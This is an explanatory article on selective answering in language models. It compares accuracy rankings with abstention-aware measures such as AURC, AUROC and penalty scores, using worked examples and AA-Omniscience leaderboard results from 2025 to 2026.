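# Do accuracy rankings of language models predict how they rank when they may decline to answer?

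## Accuracy, abstention and the two kinds of ranking

Evaluators usually give language models the same questions, and most leaderboards rank the models by accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly. Under this measure, a reply of "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. A second kind of ranking lets a model abstain, or decline to answer, without treating that as an error, and gives credit for making few errors on the questions it does answer. This ranking compares models on selective answering, the ability to answer some questions and abstain on the rest.

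Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B declines 30 and answers 70, of which it gets 60 right and 10 wrong. Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, is 100% for A and 70% for B. A has the higher accuracy, 70% to 60%, but B has the lower selective risk. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered questions, which is 30% for A and about 14% (10 of 70) for B.

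Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is, which the penalty score represents with a number, L. The score gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, averaged over all questions. A scores 0.70 − 0.30L and B scores 0.60 − 0.10L, so they tie at L = 0.5. A wins below that, and at L = 0 the score is the same as accuracy. At L = 1, B leads by 0.50 to 0.40. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists the L = 1 version as "effective reliability". A trivia game might justify an L close to zero. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names finance, healthcare and law as fields where a mistake is far worse than passing the case to a person.

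The comparison is a little unfair to A, which never abstained. Suppose A attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the evaluator withholds the 30 answers with the lowest scores. If 25 of those 30 were wrong, A would keep 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and beat B at the same coverage whatever L is. If the scores were no better than random, the 30 withheld answers would include only about 9 errors, so A, with the same overall accuracy of 70%, would keep about 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and lose to B whatever L is.

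### The reject option

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could reject smudged ones. It set out two possible goals, which were to minimise the expected loss, given a loss for each outcome, or to minimise errors at a given rejection rate. Ranking language models by penalty score follows the first goal, and ranking them by selective risk at a fixed coverage follows the second. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule and gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

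Under Chow's rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives it, an error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and the model answers only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the exact probability does not matter once it is above the threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A penalty score with L = 4 sets the same threshold, because an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8.

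El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to modern neural networks. They took a trained image classifier without changing it, used its largest output as the confidence score, and chose a threshold on labelled examples so that the error rate would stay below a target with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network answered for almost 60% of the test images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that, when it answered, the right label would be missing from its top five guesses at most 2% of the time. They also noted that the confidence score need not be a true probability, as long as it ranks the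 answers well.

### Two ways to abstain

A language model can decline in its own words, so the evaluator has to judge whether a reply is a refusal. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test centred on questions that a model should decline, passes each reply to a second language model, which is instructed to look for phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I can't say" and for objections to the question itself. Wen and colleagues class replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, and a scoring scheme needs a rule for counting them.

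Alternatively, the model can answer every question while a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The operator can set the threshold on held-out questions with known answers so that errors stay within a chosen limit, as Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) do in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Both arrangements predate language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a rejector that uses the predictor's output from one that forms a single model with the predictor.

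When a model declines in its own words, each run gives an evaluator only one coverage and one selective risk to use in ranking it. With an outside threshold, the evaluator can change the setting and get a new pair of figures from the same answers each time.

A model's own decision to abstain may work more like an outside threshold on its confidence than it appears to. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions to four models, first with no way to abstain and then with "abstain" as a fifth option. Confidence recorded in the first round predicted abstention in the second, as if each model compared it with a threshold. Its effect was roughly ten times that of the alternative explanations they tried, such as the wording and topic of the question. When they shifted the internal activity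 of one of the four, Gemma 3 27B, towards the pattern typical of high confidence, it abstained less, and shifting it the other way made it abstain more. They left out of the analysis a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions. So a model's own abstentions depend on its confidence and also on how readily it declines, which an evaluator cannot set as precisely as an outside threshold.

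### Where confidence scores come from

The most direct source is token probability. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probabilities of the tokens in its answer can serve as a score. Multiplying them penalises long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean. For example, tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have a product of 0.43 and a geometric mean of 0.76. This correction is common but not obviously right, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also keeps an uncorrected version because that version performed well too.

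A model can also state its confidence. Kim and Kang prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Wen and colleagues review studies that found models' stated confidence too high.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires no access to probabilities. The evaluator asks the same question several times and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the score, so 7 matching replies out of 10 give 0.7. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines agreement with stated confidence by taking the majority answer from four attempts and averaging the confidence stated in the attempts that agree with it.

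Finally, the model that wrote an answer can also score it. In P(True), the model judges whether its finished answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) compares this method with stated confidence and token probability.

### Measures of selective answering

Suppose model C answers five questions. Its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Model D has the same confidence scores and results, except that its least confident answer is right. As the confidence threshold is lowered, each model gives its answers one at a time, starting with the most confident.

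| Answers kept | Coverage | Selective risk, C | Selective risk, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 20% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. It need not be smooth or rise steadily. Raising the threshold to go from four answers to three increases both models' selective risk, because the rule withholds a right answer. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that selective risk at full coverage is the ordinary error rate. When every model answers everything, an accuracy ranking therefore compares the curves only at their right-hand end.

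AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. With five answers it is the average of the five selective risks, 0.197 for C and 0.157 for D. If two curves cross, each model is better at some coverages, but AURC doesn't show at which ones. AURC also weighs confident errors very heavily. With five answers, an error in the most confident answer adds more than eleven times as much to the total as an error in the least confident, because it counts at every threshold and is the only answer counted at the strictest one. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Their alternative divides the number of errors among the answered questions by the number of all questions, instead of by the number answered, and it substantially changed the ranking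 of methods on five of their six data sets.

AUROC measures separation, which is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of accuracy. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The name refers to another curve, which *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes as the share of right answers kept, plotted against the share of wrong answers kept, as the threshold moves. Model C has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer scores higher in five of them, so C's AUROC is 0.83. Model D differs from C only in having one more right answer, and it has a better AURC. But the right answer scores higher in only two of D's four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

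Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Good calibration does not guarantee good separation, or vice versa. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person has perfect separation but terrible calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence on every question has perfect calibration, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

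How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on both the model and how its confidence is measured. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models on four data sets fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured token probabilities. The average AUROC of token probability was 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.70, which was better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt.

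### What a selective ranking can mean

A ranking on selective answering can show either which model performs best when it may abstain or which model's confidence best marks its own errors. According to Traub and colleagues, a system can avoid passing on errors by making fewer of them or by catching those it makes. Performance with abstention depends on both, and evaluators measure it with AURC, selective risk at a fixed coverage or the penalty score. AUROC measures only how well a model catches its errors.

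Whether accuracy predicts the selective ranking depends on whether models are ranked by performance with abstention or by AUROC. Performance with abstention depends partly on accuracy, so the arithmetic alone should produce some agreement between the two rankings. We still need to find out how often differences in separation reverse the accuracy ranking. AUROC's formula has no term for accuracy, so a model that is right 60% of the time can score above one that is right 90% of the time, and any link between accuracy and AUROC is a finding about actual models and tests. Servajean and Servajean give one reason to expect a link. They argue that skill at a task limits the information available for judging one's own answers, so a difference in AUROC may be a by-product of a difference in skill.

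When models abstain in their own words, penalty scores also depend on how readily each model declines. A model with excellent separation could still score badly because it almost never says "I don't know", or because it says so far too often for the penalty used.

Spearman's rank correlation is the usual measure of how far two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four models differ only in that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.8, so two rankings can correlate highly and still have different leaders. Because a lower AURC is better, a strong *negative* correlation between accuracy and AURC values means that the two rankings agree.

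## Why two models can change places: the arithmetic

A model's accuracy determines only the full-coverage end of its risk-coverage curve, where it answers every question. The rest of the curve depends on where its wrong answers fall when its answers are ranked by confidence, so a model that trails when it has to answer everything can lead once it may abstain. We can work out by arithmetic alone when this can happen and how much better the trailing model's confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones.

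### Ten questions, two models

Models E and F answer the same ten questions. E gets seven right and F gets six. The table lists each model's answers from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong. Each row gives the selective risk when the evaluator keeps that answer and all those above it.

| Coverage | E's answer | Selective risk, E | F's answer | Selective risk, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
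| 10% | R | 0% | R | 0% |
| 20% | W | 50% | R | 0% |
| 30% | R | 33% | R | 0% |
| 40% | R | 25% | R | 0% |
| 50% | W | 40% | R | 0% |
| 60% | R | 33% | R | 0% |
| 70% | R | 29% | W | 14% |
| 80% | R | 25% | W | 25% |
| 90% | W | 33% | W | 33% |
| 100% | R | 30% | W | 40% |

E leads only in the last row, where both models answer every question. They tie at 10%, 80% and 90% coverage, and F leads from 20% to 70%. At 60% coverage, for example, E has made two errors in six answers and F has made none.

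E's ten selective risks add up to 2.99 and F's to 1.13, so their AURCs are about 0.30 and 0.11. For AUROC, pairing each of E's seven right answers with each of its three wrong ones makes 21 pairs. One right answer ranks above E's first error, three above its second and six above its third, so the right answer ranks higher in 10 of the 21 pairs. E's AUROC is therefore 10/21, or about 0.48, which is slightly worse than chance. F's right answers all rank above its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1.

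Most of E's poor AURC comes from one error. Luo and colleagues write AURC as a sum over the wrong answers, each weighted by its place in the confidence ranking. With ten answers, an error in second place adds (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10)/10, or about 0.19. F's four errors together add only about 0.11 because they come last.

A real model can have a curve like E's. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was 85.3% accurate over all its answers but 55.1% accurate over the 30% it was most confident about.

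### When the order can change

When two models answer the same share of the questions, the gap in their accuracy limits how soon the less accurate one can overtake the other. Each abstention removes at most one error, so a model that makes ten more errors per hundred questions must abstain on at least ten to tie. It ties at ten only if all the answers it withholds are wrong and all those the other model withholds are right, as happens with E and F at 90% coverage. A model with a ten-point lead in accuracy therefore stays ahead as long as both models answer more than 90% of the questions, but a two-point lead guarantees this only above 98%.

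At lower coverage, selective risk depends on how a model ranks its answers by confidence. If the two models' risk-coverage curves never cross, the more accurate model has lower selective risk at every coverage, and therefore a lower AURC. With a well-chosen threshold, it can also match or beat the other model's penalty score for any L by answering the same share of questions with fewer errors.

If two models separate right answers from wrong ones equally well at every threshold, the more accurate model has the lower selective risk at every level of coverage. Suppose that, for both models, a threshold that lets through 20% of the wrong answers lets through 80% of the right ones. On 100 questions, a model with 70% accuracy then keeps 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones, while a model with 60% accuracy keeps 48 right and 8 wrong. The first model answers more questions and makes fewer errors. If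 it withholds six more answers to match the other's coverage, it still has at most 6 errors against 8. A similar argument works at every other threshold.

An equal AUROC is a weaker condition, because models can reach the same AUROC with errors at different places in their rankings. Traub and colleagues give an example with three rankings of 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and AUROC but different AURCs. The third has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the first but a better AURC, because the first has an error near the top of its ranking.

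They found the same thing in real data from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better separation than another but a worse AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones were mostly responsible for its worse AURC. The photographs behind those confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A reversal in AURC can therefore come from a few bad labels in the test rather than from a weakness in the model.

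When curves do cross, the right choice depends on how many questions the operator needs answered. Cattelan and Silva plot an example from image recognition. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a state-of-the-art classifier with excellent accuracy, never got its error rate on the images it answered below 5%, however many it rejected. Another classifier, ViT-B/32-224-SAM, got down to 2% by answering for 36.2% of the images. An operator who could tolerate only 2% errors could not have used EfficientNet-V2-XL with its original confidence scores.

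AURC handles such cases by averaging selective risk over all coverage levels. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this estimates the expected selective risk if coverage were picked uniformly at random. Few operators choose coverage that way. A hospital that needs answers to 90% of its questions gains nothing from a model's low risk at 30% coverage, but AURC gives both levels equal weight.

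### How much of each measure is accuracy

Comparing a random ranking of a model's answers with a perfect one shows how far AURC follows accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, points out that with a random ranking, selective risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so AURC equals that rate too. With a perfect ranking, a model with accuracy *a* makes no errors until coverage reaches *a*. Beyond that point, its selective risk is 1 − *a*/coverage. With many questions, AURC is then (1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

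| Accuracy | AURC, random ranking | AURC, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.094 |
| 70% | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 80% | 0.200 | 0.021 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.005 |

Both columns fall as accuracy rises, so AURC follows accuracy partly by construction. If every model ranked its answers equally well, sorting models by AURC would give the same order as sorting them by accuracy. But the AURC ranges at different accuracies overlap a great deal, so a model with 60% accuracy and a perfect ranking of its answers would narrowly beat one with 90% accuracy and a random ranking.

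AUROC has no such link to accuracy. Suppose E answered seven more questions correctly, and each new answer ranked just below a different one of its existing right answers in confidence. Its accuracy would rise from 70% to 82%, and its AURC would improve from 0.30 to 0.17. Its AUROC would still be 0.48, because each comparison of a right answer with a wrong one would occur twice.

The alternative to AURC that Traub and colleagues propose, called AUGRC, shows exactly how accuracy and AUROC trade off:

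AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½ × (1 − *a*)²

This is the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence, so lower values are better. The second term depends only on accuracy. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves the result, which is not true of AURC.

The formula gives the AUROC at which a less accurate model matches a more accurate one. A model with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75 has an AUGRC of 0.0975. A model with 69% accuracy matches that AUGRC if its AUROC is 0.77. The required AUROC rises to 0.84 at 65% accuracy and 0.93 at 60%. At 55%, a model cannot match the first model's AUGRC even with perfect separation. Models with similar accuracy can therefore easily change places, but models far apart in accuracy can do so only if their AUROCs differ greatly.

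### The penalty at which the order flips

The penalty score gives a different way to compare models, because each can have its own coverage. If model A has more right answers than model B but also more wrong ones, B overtakes A once L exceeds

(right_A − right_B) / (wrong_A − wrong_B).

The numerator is how many more questions A gets right than B, and the denominator is how many more it gets wrong. For the two models in the opening 100-question example, the ratio is (70 − 60)/(30 − 10), or 0.5, which is the penalty at which their scores tied. If A has more right answers than B and no more wrong ones, no penalty can put B ahead.

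A penalty of L per wrong answer does not change the ranking when every model answers every question. The share of wrong answers is then 1 minus the accuracy, so the score is accuracy × (1 + L) − L, which rises with accuracy. But suppose E answers all ten questions and gets seven right, while F answers only the six it is most confident about and gets them all right. The break-even penalty is (7 − 6)/(3 − 0), or one third. Above that, F ranks higher, and E cannot catch up by withholding answers, because no confidence threshold gives it six right answers without an error.

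The break-even penalty can be very low in practice. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, it is about 0.08 between OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, based on figures in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The penalty also determines when a model should answer. The 80% threshold for L = 4 is one case of a general rule. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − L(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p*(1 + L) is greater than L. So *p* must exceed the threshold

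t = L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. Kalai and colleagues point out that an evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks, by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each mark and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, 0 and −L. The two schemes therefore rank models in the same order.

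The threshold makes the ranking depend on calibration, which AURC and AUROC don't measure. A model that decides whether to answer must compare its confidence with t. Suppose L is 3 and the model is 80% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. It will answer, because 80% is above the threshold of 75%, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. An operator who sets the threshold from outside can correct for this by testing the model on questions with known answers.

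For plain accuracy, L = 0, so the threshold is zero and the best policy is to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. Some answer must be right, so the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a probability above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, someone who knows nothing about a stranger's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date.

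So an accuracy ranking partly measures how willing each model is to guess. Model B declined 30 of its 100 questions. If it had guessed and got 12 of them right, its accuracy would have risen from 60% to 72%, above A's 70%. But its errors would have risen from 10 to 28, and its score at L = 1 would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.44. B could know more than A and still rank below it for accuracy because it declined questions on which it had a 40% chance of being right.

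### The gap to the best possible curve

Models differ in separation for several reasons, some of which also affect accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each model with the best curve possible at its accuracy, where all its right answers are ranked ahead of its wrong ones. They call the shortfall in accuracy at a given coverage the selective-classification gap. At 60% coverage, E got four of six answers right when it could have got all six, so its gap is 33 percentage points. F's gap is zero.

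Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC, which is the model's AURC minus the AURC it would have if it ranked the same answers perfectly. E's AURC is 0.299. With its ten answers in perfect order, E would have an AURC of 0.065 and would beat F, so the remaining 0.234 is excess. F has no excess, and all of its 0.113 comes from its lower accuracy.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the gap at any coverage is at most the sum of five terms: irreducible noise, limited model capacity, misordering, finite data, and a last term for imperfect optimisation and distribution shift.

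Irreducible noise is uncertainty that no model could remove, such as when a question is ambiguous or its official answer is a matter of opinion. It affects every model that takes the test, so it should widen all the gaps without favouring one model, except that a model that abstains on the ambiguous questions is affected less. In a test of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Ranking the questions at random gives an excess of at most 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so the model's confidence was of little use on the noisiest questions.

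A model has limited capacity when it is too simple to match the best possible predictor. More capacity should both raise accuracy and narrow the gap, which would make the two rankings agree. Rabanser and Papernot compared the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. From the smaller model to the larger, accuracy on MMLU rose from 59.6% to 74.5% and excess AURC fell from 0.107 to 0.082. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 68.9% and excess AURC fell from 0.114 to 0.091.

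This is weaker evidence of better ranking than it looks, because at these accuracy levels higher accuracy reduces excess AURC even when the ranking does not improve. A random ranking would have given an excess AURC of 0.31 at the smaller model's MMLU accuracy and 0.22 at the larger one's. The actual excess was 35% of the random figure for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. On ARC-Challenge it was 35% for both. Accuracy would have predicted the order by AURC here, since the larger model was more accurate and had lower selective risk overall, but the larger model was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

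Misordering is the accuracy lost because the confidence score picks the wrong questions to answer. It is the term most likely to reverse a ranking, since it can vary widely between two models with the same accuracy. Improving calibration often doesn't change it. For example, if a correction turns every 90% into 70% and every 80% into 60%, the answers stay in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It can change the order when each question has three or more possible answers, but Rabanser and Papernot show that this requires an unusual combination of scores.

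The finite-data term reflects chance in the choice of test questions, and is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. It affects selective rankings more than accuracy rankings, because selective risk is measured on fewer answers. With 1,000 questions and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.9 percentage points at full coverage. At 20% coverage only 200 answers remain, and the standard error for the same error rate rises to about 2.1 points. Two models with similar error rates can therefore change places at low coverage by chance alone.

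The last term covers training that stops short of the best fit the model could reach, and distribution shift, which occurs when the questions a system is later given differ from those it was tuned on. Shift can worsen both accuracy and the ordering of answers, and it may affect some models more than others. The theory therefore does not guarantee that a selective ranking from one test will hold on another.

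The sum of these five terms is an upper limit on the gap, and one change can affect several of them, so they do not divide the gap into exact shares. For instance, a more capable model may also produce better confidence scores, which would reduce misordering as well as the capacity term. The decomposition helps explain why accuracy and selective answering might improve together, but we cannot use it to calculate how much of a particular reversal comes from each cause.

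The arithmetic also can't show how common reversals are, because E and F are invented and their answers could have come in any order. How often real models change places depends on how much they differ in separation compared with how much they differ in accuracy, and we can only learn that by measuring both in real models.

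## Leaderboards that subtract points for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience is a public leaderboard that ranks models by both accuracy and a penalty score on the same questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 and has kept adding new models. Its results now cover a year and show how often the most accurate model also has the best penalty score.

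The original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics from contract law to programming languages. Models get no search engine or other tools. The prompt tells the model to say when it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second language model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. A reply is partly right if it is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

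The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. This is the penalty score with L = 1, multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partly right replies count as zero, like abstentions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. If *a* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, the index is 100 × (*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)), so any one of the three figures can be calculated from the other two.

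### The first results

At the launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but led the index with 4.8. Only two other models scored above zero.

GPT-5 got 39 of every hundred questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61, or about 49. Opus got 36 right and had an index of 4.8, so it gave about 31 wrong answers. GPT-5 therefore had 3 more right answers than Opus but 18 more wrong ones, and Opus overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.16 of the credit for a right one. The published accuracies are whole percentages, so the true break-even penalty could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.22. Opus overtakes Grok 4, which gave about 39 wrong answers per hundred questions, at a penalty of about 0.38.

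Opus also declined or only partly answered about 33 of every 100 questions. If it had guessed correctly on 3 of those 33, it would have matched GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5's lead may therefore come only from guessing more often.

A model with a higher index does not always give more reliable answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, was right on only 16% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 26%, which gives it an index of about −6. GPT-5 scored lower, at −10, although its accuracy was 23 points higher. But if we leave out the partly right replies, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Both models lost points on average for each answer, and Haiku scored higher because it gave fewer than half as many answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.5 instead of 1, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5.

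Jackson and colleagues also compared the results with model size for models with publicly released weights. Accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size alone did not predict the index. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, scored above models of similar or larger size. General ability was also a poor predictor of the index. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores well behind the leaders on most tests, had a better index than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast.

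### A year of changing leaders

| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | Grok 4 | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| November 2026 (new version) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

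The most accurate model led the index on two of these six dates. In the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) put Grok 4 just ahead of GPT-5 on accuracy. Within weeks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in both rankings. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. That was enough to give it an index of 13 despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Claude Fable 5 also led both rankings, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its 7-point lead on the index in June mainly to higher accuracy.

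The rankings disagreed when the top models had similar accuracy. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's board, at 57%. *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (bb.lv, 2026) gave its hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's index of 33 implies an accuracy of about 55%, about 2 points below GPT-5.5's. But GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and Gemini on about 22%, so GPT-5.5's index was only 20.

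Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September, is more accurate than Fable 5 but has the same score on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2%, a record at the time, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong ones, which cancel out on the index. Fable 5.1 is the better model only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

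In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to the company's methodology page. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published from the first version. It also corrected others and added new ones. Because of these changes, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The index is now called the Net Score.

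On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* board at the start of November, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones, and Carbon gave about 59 and 5. Carbon ranks above Fable 5.1 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. About 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable 5.1's.

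This gap is harder to attribute to guessing than the 2025 gap between GPT-5 and Opus. Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of questions, and it would have to get about one in four of those right to match Fable 5.1's accuracy. Opus needed only about one in eleven to match GPT-5's.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can have been at most about 48%. Argon would pass Carbon only if a wrong answer lost at least three or four times as many points as a right one gained. Of these three models, Fable 5.1 is therefore best when the penalty for errors is small, Carbon is best over a wide middle range, and Argon is perhaps best when the penalty is very large.

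### Rank correlations for twelve models

Published figures allow a comparison of twelve models, not just the leaders, on the first version of the test. The table gives each model's results at about the date shown, with wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
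| Claude Fable 5 | Sept 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Aug 2026 | 61% | 24% | 62% | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apr 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2026 | 54% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2026 | 51% | 41% | 85% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Jan 2026 | 43% | 33% | 58% | 10 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
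| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and the index is about 0.95, so the two orders are nearly the same. This probably overstates the agreement among models that a buyer would compare at one time. The twelve models span ten months in which accuracy rose a lot, and most of them are leading models. Their accuracies range from 16% to 67%, and only a huge difference in wrong answers could reverse a lead of 30 or 40 points, so the index has to follow accuracy fairly closely. Among the four models from November 2025, the rank correlation is exactly 0, but that figure is no more typical, because Jackson and colleagues singled out those models partly because they contrast. A fair estimate would need the full results for every model on one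 date.

Hallucination rate, by contrast, has a rank correlation of about 0.36 with accuracy, so the more accurate models tended to have *higher* hallucination rates. With only twelve models, this correlation could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that more accurate models have lower hallucination rates.

### What the hallucination rate leaves out

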